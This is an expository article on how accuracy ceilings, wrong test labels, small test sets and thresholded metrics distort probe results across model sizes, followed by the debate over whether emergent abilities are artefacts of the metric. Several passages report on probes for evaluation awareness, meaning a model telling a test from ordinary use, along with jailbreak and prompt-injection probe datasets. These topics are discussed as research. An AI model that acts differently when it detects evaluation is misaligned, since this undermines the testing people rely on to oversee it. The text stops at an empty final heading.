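# How accuracy ceilings and thresholded metrics distort probing results across model sizes

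## Probes, the scores they are given, and comparison across model sizes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the text. The property may be grammatical, such as part of speech, or related to safety, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Researchers also compare probes across models of different sizes to learn whether larger models represent the property more clearly. Their findings depend partly on the score they choose. Accuracy cannot go above 1, so differences among good probes look small, and a score with a cut-off can make a steady improvement look sudden.

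A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called its activation, which has a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the activation from one layer at one token, and trains a classifier to predict the label from it. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe learns. Belinkov (2021) surveys the method's uses and weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers* and traces what may be the first examples to 2015 work on word embeddings.

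The usual classifier is logistic regression. For an activation x it computes a weighted sum and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of x, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to give the correct labels of the training examples high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever a flat boundary perfectly separates the training examples by label.

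In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on true and false statements, which they made by filling templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. They took the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement, at layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, then trained on a random 80% of the statements and tested on the other 20%. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation had only two entries and that fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. If "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" has the activation (1.2, 0.7), the weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.2, and p is 0.90. If "The city of Toronto is in Canada" has the activation (0.1, 1.1), the sum is −0.4 and p is 0.40, which is below 0.5, so the probe misclassifies this true statement as false.

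A probe must be tested on examples it wasn't trained on, because a linear probe on a large model has enough weights to memorise a small training set. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used a last-token probe with 3,584 weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, and their smallest training set had 32 examples. A probe with so many more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, even scrambled ones. For their own true/false data, Wu and Wei held out whole relations, so that a probe trained on some kinds of fact, such as where people were born, was tested on other kinds.

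Researchers usually take a high score on held-out examples as a sign that the activations contain the property in a readable form, and a low score as a sign that it is missing or unusable. Belinkov doubts both readings. In his example, a score of 87.8 means little without comparison to a probe's score on a randomised version of the model, or to the score of the best available classifier. A good score also does not show whether the model uses the information.

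### Four scores

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the probe's top choice is the correct label. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 1/K with K equally common labels, or 0.5 with two. If some labels are more common than others, a probe can beat 1/K by always choosing the most common one. For example, a probe that always answers "true" gets 0.9 on a test in which 90% of the statements are true. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, whatever the mix of labels.

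Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(correct label)

The best log loss is 0, and there is no worst value, because the loss on an item grows without limit as the predicted probability of its correct label approaches zero. Voita and Titov (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that a uniform guess among K labels has a loss of log₂ K bits per item, so chance with two labels is 1 bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, coded 0 or 1. Its best value is 0, and a probe that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

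The same outputs can look good on one of these scores and mediocre on another. The table below gives invented outputs for probes on a small, a medium and a large model, tested on the same four statements. Each output is the predicted probability that the statement is true.

| Statement or score | Correct label | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
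| Toronto is in Canada | true | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log loss (bits) | | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.063 |

For the small model, the probe misclassifies the Toronto statement, so its accuracy is 0.75. Its AUROC is perfect because both true statements score above both false ones. Accuracy and AUROC are the same for the medium model, although the probe's scores on the three statements it already classified correctly are much closer to the true labels. Log loss and the Brier score both fall by roughly 40%. From the medium model to the large one, only the Toronto score changes, from 0.45 to 0.51. This raises accuracy to 1.00 but barely changes log loss.

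Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, scored each probe by its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5, and also by the share of sentence pairs in which it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart. The pair score is closely related to AUROC. Both measure ranking, so neither depends on where the cut-off is set.

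### One probe per model

To compare sizes, researchers start with a model family, a set of models built with nearly the same architecture and training recipe. Wu and Wei's models included the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model needs its own probe because activation vectors differ in length between sizes, and even at equal length, the hundredth entry need not represent the same thing in two models. Wu and Wei therefore drew training examples from the same dataset for each model, scored every probe on the same 36,000 test examples, and averaged over three random seeds.

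They then plotted the score against the number of parameters on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On an ordinary axis, the four smallest Qwen2.5 models would fall within the first tenth of the plot. With a million labels and a larger probe that takes every layer and every token as input, AUROC on true/false statements rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to about 0.94 in the largest, with the points curving toward 1.

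Studies differ in how they choose which layer to probe. Wu and Wei tried several relative depths for their last-token probe and chose one for each seed. Li and Kim always used the final layer, and they acknowledge that the choice of layer can change accuracy substantially. Scores also depend on the number of labels. On Wu and Wei's true/false data, the larger probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error on the 0.5-billion model, but only 240 on the 72-billion model. At 1,000 labels, the probe would therefore be early in its learning curve on the small model and late in it on the large one, so the gap between the two scores would depend on the number of labels as well as the information in the activations.

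Li and Kim's comparison is broader but less controlled. They plotted 25 models from several families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and counted how many of 67 grammar datasets a probe succeeded on for each model. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest, with considerable scatter in between. Training data and architecture vary along with size across families, so a curve within one family is easier to interpret.

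The same kind of plot works for a single model during training, with training steps on the horizontal axis and each point taken from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one stage of training. Width and number of layers stay fixed, which removes two complications. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this for five sizes of Pythia, a family whose developers published its checkpoints. Each of their test texts lists six entities with a task for each, followed by distracting tokens and a query for one entity's task. The probe predicts that task from the activation at the last token, in a fixed middle layer. Guessing among the six tasks would give an accuracy of 0.167.

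In the 1.4-billion model, accuracy rose at every one of the seven checkpoints. By the end of training the models with a billion parameters or more had all reached between 0.65 and 0.71, while those with 160 and 410 million were still near the guessing rate. (Ravulapalli and Chadha also give results for a second family, OLMo-2, but the code behind those probes is missing from their release, and they treat the numbers as descriptive only.)

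### Reading the curve

People describe such curves by saying that the score rises with size, levels off, or jumps. As model size increases, the Pythia scores appear to jump somewhere between 410 million and a billion parameters and then level off.

The way a probe is scored can produce either a plateau or a jump. A plateau may reflect a ceiling, the highest score the test can show, which is set by the metric's upper bound or by wrong labels in the test set. Near the ceiling, even a large relative improvement adds little to the score. A probe that goes from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 has halved its error, but the change is hardly visible on a plot that runs from 0.5 to 1. A jump may reflect a threshold, as with the Toronto statement above, where a small change in probability crosses 0.5 and flips the item from wrong to right. Li and Kim's success rate adds a second cut-off, because a dataset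 counts as a success only if accuracy beats a baseline by a set amount.

The larger Pythia models levelled off at around 0.7, well below the maximum possible accuracy, so that upper bound is a poor explanation for their plateau. The jump is harder to judge because accuracy measures only whether the probe ranked the right task first. A probe on the 410-million-parameter model could have ranked it second most of the time, and the curve would not show it.

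These readings matter because researchers base claims about models on them. A flat stretch near a perfect score suggests that the representation is complete and does not improve in larger models. A chance-level score in small models suggests that they lack the property. Marks and Tegmark concluded that language models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale", though they had more evidence than an accuracy curve. In their visualisations, the 7-billion-parameter model grouped number comparisons by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". Probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models also generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of statement.

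Other researchers use the curve of probe score against model size to make forecasts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that probes for evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to tell a test from ordinary use, gain AUROC with model size along a power law in four families. Such a rise cannot continue indefinitely, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. However, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no smooth rise within either of two families. In Qwen2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. These scores are too far below 1 for a ceiling to explain the drops. Model width, the best layer and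 the number of labels a probe needs also change with model size, so the metric is one of several confounds.

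## Why gains shrink as a probe nears a perfect score

The metric's upper bound, wrong test labels, and a small test set can each hide differences between models near the ceiling. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the size of each effect.

### The bound of the metric

Suppose a linear probe's weighted sums follow one normal distribution (a bell curve) for true statements and another for false ones, with the same standard deviation. The separation, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means divided by that standard deviation. If false statements average −1, true ones average 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then d′ is 2.

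With equal numbers of true and false statements, the best cut-off lies halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The probe classifies an item correctly if its score falls on the right side, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. AUROC compares the scores of a random true statement and a random false one. The difference between them has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add, so

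AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

As a worked example, the table applies both formulas to separations that rise in equal steps.

| Separation d′ | Accuracy | Gain | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | | 0.76 | |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.983 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.044 | 0.998 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.017 | 0.9998 | 0.002 |

At a separation of 4, the probe gets 2.3% of test items wrong, and increasing the separation to 5 can raise accuracy only by correcting those items. Accuracy therefore rises by less than 2 points, even though the probe makes about a quarter as many errors.

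AUROC flattens sooner than accuracy, even though it needs no threshold. Its value at any separation equals the accuracy at a separation 1.41 times as large. At a separation of d′ = 4, AUROC rounds to 1.00, while accuracy rounds to 0.98. Switching from accuracy to AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold therefore moves scores closer to the ceiling.

In Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 curve for true and false statements, AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.944. Under the two-normal model, this means the separation grows from about 1.3 to 2.2. If the separation grew by the same amount again, AUROC would reach only 0.988, a gain of 0.04 compared with the earlier 0.12. On a plot, the larger models would appear to have stopped improving.

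Converting AUROC to separation can also show that a shrinking difference is partly real. Wu and Wei's larger probe beat their last-token probe by 0.08 in AUROC on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by less than 0.005 on the 72-billion-parameter model. If the gap in separation had stayed the same, the upper limit on AUROC would have reduced the lead to about 0.04. The lead fell much further because the gap in separation also narrowed, from 0.4 on the small model (1.3 against 0.9) to less than 0.1 on the large one.

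These conversions are approximate because real probe scores need not be normally distributed or equally spread. Some test sets also mix easy and hard items. In Wu and Wei's jailbreak dataset, one row in five contains an encoded request, such as one with every letter shifted by 13 places. Suppose a probe separates the plain requests perfectly but can only guess on the encoded ones. Its accuracy stays at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, even if the two classes of plain requests move further apart.

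### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose that a share η of the test labels in a two-class task is wrong, at random. A probe with true accuracy a gets credit for its correct answers where the label is right, and for its wrong answers where the label is wrong. Its observed accuracy is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = a(1 − 2η) + η

If 2% of labels are wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy a scores 0.98a + 0.02(1 − a), so a perfect probe scores 98%. Probes with true accuracies of 98% and 99% score 96.1% and 97.0%. The first makes twice as many errors as the second, but its observed error rate is only 1.3 times as high. The wrong labels shrink this ratio less when accuracy is far from the ceiling. For true accuracies of 80% and 90%, the true ratio is also 2, and the observed ratio is 1.8. If the two labels are equally common, AUROC follows the same formula, with the true AUROC in place of a.

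Error rates of this size are common in published test sets. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen benchmarks on which language models already scored well. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In one flawed arithmetic problem, you have 14 bags and the question is how many bags you have, but the official answer is 2. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was flawed, when the best models scored around 95% on it. On four of the fifteen benchmarks, flawed questions outnumbered the models' reported errors. The true share may be higher, since the method misses a bad question whenever every model agrees with the official answer.

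Not all the leftover errors were label noise. Even after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the flawed questions, no model got a perfect score on most of the tasks. They reported numbers of errors instead of accuracy because accuracies in the high 90s barely differ. They studied language models' answers, but wrong labels in a test set cause the same problem for a probe.

According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), benchmark labels rarely change after release, and people who build later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, so it can flag questions with a suspicious pattern. Among the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

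The formula above assumes that label errors are random. If systematic errors also occur in the training labels, a probe can learn them, and they don't lower its score. This may have happened in Wu and Wei's general-harm dataset, which pairs harmful requests with harmless twins. A label check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the request labelled harmful seemed too mild or unclear. If each flagged pair had one wrong label, 2.6% of the labels would be wrong, and with random errors AUROC could not exceed 0.974. Yet the line that Wu and Wei fitted to their results puts the 72-billion model at about 0.99, and no model lies more than 0.012 from that line. Either many of the flags are mistaken or the probe has learned to tell the two sides of a pair apart, which is possible even when the request labelled harmful is mild. A score above the expected ceiling is therefore a reason to check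 the labels, and does not necessarily reflect a better model.

Random errors in training labels average out as the training set grows, but more training does not help with wrong test labels. Those need relabelling, which takes less work if people check only the doubtful items. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this approach for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their predictions conflicted with the existing label, and human experts then judged the minority that looked suspicious.

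### Too few test items

Even with perfect labels, a test set is only a sample, so by chance it may contain a few more or fewer of the items that a probe gets wrong. Near the ceiling, the difference between two models' scores can be just as small.

A standard formula gives the number of test items needed to tell two accuracies p₁ and p₂ apart. At the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), and with a separate test set for each model, each set needs

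n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table gives worked examples. In every row, the better probe makes half as many true errors as the other.

| True accuracies | Test conditions | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 96% | separate test sets | about 550 each |
| 98% and 99% | separate test sets | about 2,300 each |
| 98% and 99% | separate test sets, 2% of labels wrong | about 5,700 each |
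| 98% and 99% | same items, half of the better probe's errors shared | about 1,600 |
| 98% and 99% | same items, all of the better probe's errors shared | about 800 |

The number of errors matters more than the number of items. In each of the top two rows, the weaker probe makes about 45 errors and the better one about half as many. A probe that is right 98% of the time makes 45 errors only on a longer test. Wrong labels mean the test must be longer still, because they add errors unrelated to the difference between the models.

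Testing both models on the same items helps because some items are hard for every model. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between them, so a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the items on which they disagree. With separate test sets, one model may happen to get more of the hard items, which adds noise to the comparison. How many fewer items a shared test needs depends on how much the probes' errors overlap. If the errors were statistically independent, it would still need about 2,300 items.

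Small gains near a perfect score are even harder to detect on grammar benchmarks. For within-dataset tests on a dataset of 2,000 sentences, Li and Kim trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and tested it on the other 400. On 400 sentences, 98% accuracy means 8 errors and 99% means 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and Kim averaged over 100 random splits, which helps because different splits hold out different sentences. But all the splits draw on the same 2,000 sentences, which come in near-identical pairs.

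Wu and Wei's test sets have 36,000 rows, but the rows are not all independent. Their prompt-injection test set has 1,800 pairs of requests, each placed in ten different surrounding texts. A pair that is hard to tell apart in one text is likely to be hard in the others, so the effective sample is much smaller than 36,000.

Agreement between repeated runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. On general harm, AUROC typically had a standard deviation of only 0.0003 across random seeds. But every run used the same test rows, so this figure includes variation from training the probe but not from the choice of test items.

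### What makes a task easy to saturate

A probe reaches the ceiling quickly if the label can be predicted from surface features of the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from some simple part of the input, such as which words occur, and the ceiling is the score it could reach from the whole input. Garg calls the distance between them headroom. When headroom is small, a high score is weak evidence about what the model has computed, and a larger model has little room to improve.

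Wu and Wei trained a classifier on 14 public safety datasets as a baseline, using only which words and two-word phrases occurred in each text and no language model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Even a very small language model retains a lot of information about which words are in its input, so probes on models of every size can score well when those words are enough to separate the classes. This also helps explain why probes trained on 32 labels already score near the ceiling on many public safety datasets.

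Removing such cues is hard. For their general-harm dataset, Wu and Wei had the language model Claude write each harmful request and its harmless twin, while a program tracked words that often appeared in only one of the two. By the end, "own" still appeared only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmful one. An editing pass reduced this gap to 5,988. In their true/false data, one kind of statement gives a person's first name, and spelling alone often reveals the answer. For example, "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Angelo" is false, and the true version has "Gen'ichi". A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this kind of statement.

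Training probes on many labels can also push the scores of both small and large models toward the ceiling. A small model may represent a property faintly, spread over many directions in its activations, so that a probe can detect it only with enough labels. On general harm, the 0.5-billion model needed about 560,000 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90, while the 72-billion model needed about 120. A researcher with a million labels would report that both models score above 0.90, and a reader could easily miss that the smaller model needed several thousand times as many labels to reach that score.

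### A flat score or a flat representation

A flat curve across model sizes can mean that the score has saturated and can no longer register improvements in the activations, or that the representation has saturated and larger models no longer separate the classes any better. Distinguishing the two requires another measurement.

One option is to estimate the separation directly from the probe's outputs on held-out items. As a worked example, suppose that true statements average 6 and false ones −2 on a medium model, with a standard deviation of 2. On a large model they average 9 and −3.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The separations are 4 and 5, while both AUROCs round to 1.00. The score has saturated and the representation has not. If both separations had been 4, the flat curve would have been an accurate picture, at least for this probe and these items. (Voita and Titov made a related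 observation when they found probes with similar accuracies but different description lengths, meaning that the labels took different numbers of bits to transmit to someone who had the activations.)

The distance between the means has to be divided by the standard deviation because multiplying all of a probe's weights by ten also multiplies that distance by ten, even though the activations contain no more information. Wrong labels lower the estimated separation, since a mislabeled item counts toward the wrong mean and widens the spread. With 2% of labels wrong at random, separations of 4 and 5 would be estimated as 3.4 and 3.9.

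Comparing a coarse score with a finer one on the same probes can also expose a ceiling. Li and Kim tested whether their probes were detecting how probable a sentence was. They retrained the probes on grammatical sentences to which the model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability, then counted how many of the previously successful probes still succeeded. This success rate was at its ceiling for all but the smallest models, which alone would suggest that the change made no difference. But mean accuracy changed by −3.2 to +6.1 percentage points depending on the model, and some of the drops were statistically significant. The drops are small, so Li and Kim's conclusion that the probes detect grammaticality is still reasonable.

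If a curve flattens below the metric's bound, wrong labels may be the cause. Wu and Wei's policy-violation task, in which the probe must judge whether a text breaks a given rule, has the flattest curves in their study. In the Gemma-4 family, their fitted exponents imply that a sixfold increase in model size cuts the AUROC error (1 minus AUROC) by only about 7%, compared with about 45% for true and false statements with the same models and kind of probe. Larger Gemma-4 models may represent rule violations hardly any better than smaller ones, but label noise could also explain the small gain. The policy labels come from a mixture of human votes, category lists and language-model judges, and Wu and Wei suspect that they are noisier than the labels for the other tasks.

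Relabelling would help to decide between these explanations. If wrong labels are responsible, a reviewer who rechecks the items where the largest model's probe disagrees with the label should often agree with the probe. Scores from other models also help, because the ceiling on a test set must be at least as high as the best score any probe has reached on it, apart from sampling error. On policy violation, the fitted line for Qwen2.5 reaches an AUROC of about 0.94 at 72 billion parameters, so random label errors could not explain a curve that levelled off well below 0.94 on the same test.

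A flat curve might also mean that the probe is too simple to find what larger models have added. Wu and Wei tested this on true and false statements by replacing the linear classifier in their last-token probe with a small neural network. Across 13 models, the widest network lowered AUROC by 0.001 on average. Reading more of the activations made a bigger difference on small models, where the all-layer probe led by 0.08. It therefore makes sense to try other layers, other tokens and a more flexible classifier before calling a representation saturated.

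Finally, the input itself may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the best achievable prediction can be calculated exactly. One probe predicted the total precision of the studies, which depends on how much the true effect varies from study to study, a hidden quantity. When Garg moved the models to data with relatively more sampling noise, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best R² achievable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. Without that comparison, the drop in the probe's R² could be mistaken for a breakdown in the representation. For real text, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe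 look closer to perfect than it is.

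## The argument that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

The best-known argument about metrics and sudden jumps concerns language models' answers, not probes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large models did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, the score stays near chance up to some point and then climbs well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

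One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

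On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason, and they don't claim that an ability needs a particular model size. They worry that if abilities can appear suddenly, harmful ones could too, and tests on small models would not predict them.

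### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They start from scaling laws, the observation that within a model family the average log loss per token tends to fall as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

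With natural logarithms, undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of a correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Suppose an answer is L tokens long, and it counts as correct only if every token is right. This metric is called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead. It is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p(N)), so it changes linearly with p.

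The table shows this for five-token answers. Its model sizes are calculated by assuming that the smallest model has 1 billion parameters and that doubling a model's size halves its loss (α = −1).

| Parameters (billions) | Loss per token | Probability of a correct token | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
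| 34 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The smallest model gets half its tokens right but almost never gets five right in a row. Exact match rises by 0.14 when the probability of a correct token goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 0.42 when it goes from 0.7 to 0.9. Edit distance falls by one token each time.

On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves this whole curve to the right by a factor of L^(1/|α|), which is 5 here, without making it steeper. A 5-billion-parameter model would have an exact match of 0.5, the same as the 1-billion model's probability of getting a single token right. The per-token curve also has a flat start, but at sizes well below 1 billion parameters. The ability looks sudden under exact match because the shift brings the flat start into the range of sizes that researchers test.

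Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If a model tends to get either the whole answer right or most of it wrong, exact-match accuracy will be higher than the formula predicts. If all five tokens are always right or wrong together, a per-token probability of 0.7 gives an exact-match accuracy of 0.7 instead of 0.17.

Even so, the formula does reasonably well on one of the standard examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. A straight line through the first two points, with size on a logarithmic axis, predicts 32% for the largest model. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy is a power law in model size, whatever the length of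 the answer. Fitting that power law to the same two points predicts about 72%. So the jump to 80% is not far from what steady improvement would give, though this forecast is made in hindsight and depends heavily on the smallest model's score. If that model's true accuracy were 2%, the prediction would drop to 56%.

### Thresholds, small tests and missing sizes

Exact match is a nonlinear metric, so equal changes in per-token probability can change the expected score by different amounts, but a small enough change in probability still changes the expected score only slightly. Multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, is discontinuous. A tiny change in probability can flip a question from wrong to right, as with the earlier statement about Toronto. The average score on a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about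 the same model size. If they flip at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match on long answers could make gradual improvement look like emergence. They called this explanation incomplete at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model chooses among options and doesn't have to get a chain of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that classification scores also have a threshold.

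They add two further causes, one of which is a test with too few items. A test of n items cannot show an accuracy between 0 and 1/n, so a small model with a low but real accuracy will often score zero. If a model has a 0.3 probability of getting each token right, its exact-match accuracy over five tokens is 0.0024, and it has a 78% chance of getting every item wrong on a 100-item test. On a 10,000-item test, the same model would get about 24 items right, compared with the 0.1 expected from guessing five digits at random.

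The other cause is having too few large models. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Any rise within that gap, however gradual, looks like a single step. In the table above, leaving out the 6.6-billion model would make exact match appear to jump from 0.17 to 0.90.

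### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on GPT-3, using multiplication of two two-digit numbers and addition of two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and performance improved steadily with size. Because the outputs were the same, the difference between the two curves can only come from the metric.

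Another experiment kept exact match but used more test problems. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This challenges the claim of emergence more directly than changing the metric does, because it shows that the small models already had some of the ability.

For models they could not query, they turned to published BIG-Bench results. If emergence belonged to the task and the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They scored each combination of task, metric and model family with an emergence score:

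emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring sizes)

The score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. A curve that rises by equal steps across four models scores 3, and one that stays flat and then jumps scores much higher. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, 4 of the 39 metrics appeared. Multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the abilities on that list.

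The 92% would be less striking if BIG-Bench also used those two metrics for most of its tasks, because they would then account for most of the emergent abilities even if the metric made no difference. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that the other metrics usually showed no jump. They also warn about multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few will look like jumps by chance.

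"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's outputs, which were available through BIG-Bench. On tasks where LaMDA's performance appeared to jump under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the paper applied the Brier score to the same outputs.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when each image was scored separately, but jumped when a sequence counted as correct only if every image in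 it was classified correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump. They cannot show how many of the reported jumps in language models arose that way, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

### Disputes over the tests

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is off by 7,000, yet it is only one edit away if each digit is a token. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can add, but it is a weaker objection to the rescoring experiment, which only had to show that the outputs were getting closer to the correct answers before exact-match scores changed. Someone who needs correct sums will still care about exact match and still see a sharp rise in it.

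Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about the plots from the larger test. Schaeffer and colleagues drew those plots with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a steep rise look gentle. Accuracy on the longer answers still rose from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. Berti and colleagues suggest that this is a significant jump, and on an ordinary axis it clearly is. But the original claim was that the change is both sharp and unpredictable. More test data leaves the rise as steep as before but makes it easier to predict, because the small models' scores are no longer zero.

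A cut-off on the emergence score is a poor test when only a few models are compared. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench analysis counted a curve as emergent only if it scored above 100, and they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. Most people would call this curve a jump, but it falls below both cut-offs. The hand-annotated list does not depend on the emergence score, however, and points to the same two metrics.

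Some jumps remain even when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite four tasks from Wei and colleagues' paper where this happened, including translation from French to English. But metrics that give partial credit are not always smooth. BLEU, a common translation score, compares sequences of one to four words with a reference translation and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so a single rate of zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a perfect three-word translation gets 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU fell sharply after a small increase in the error rate. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their argument, though this does not necessarily explain the jumps on all four tasks.

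### When the wrong options improve too

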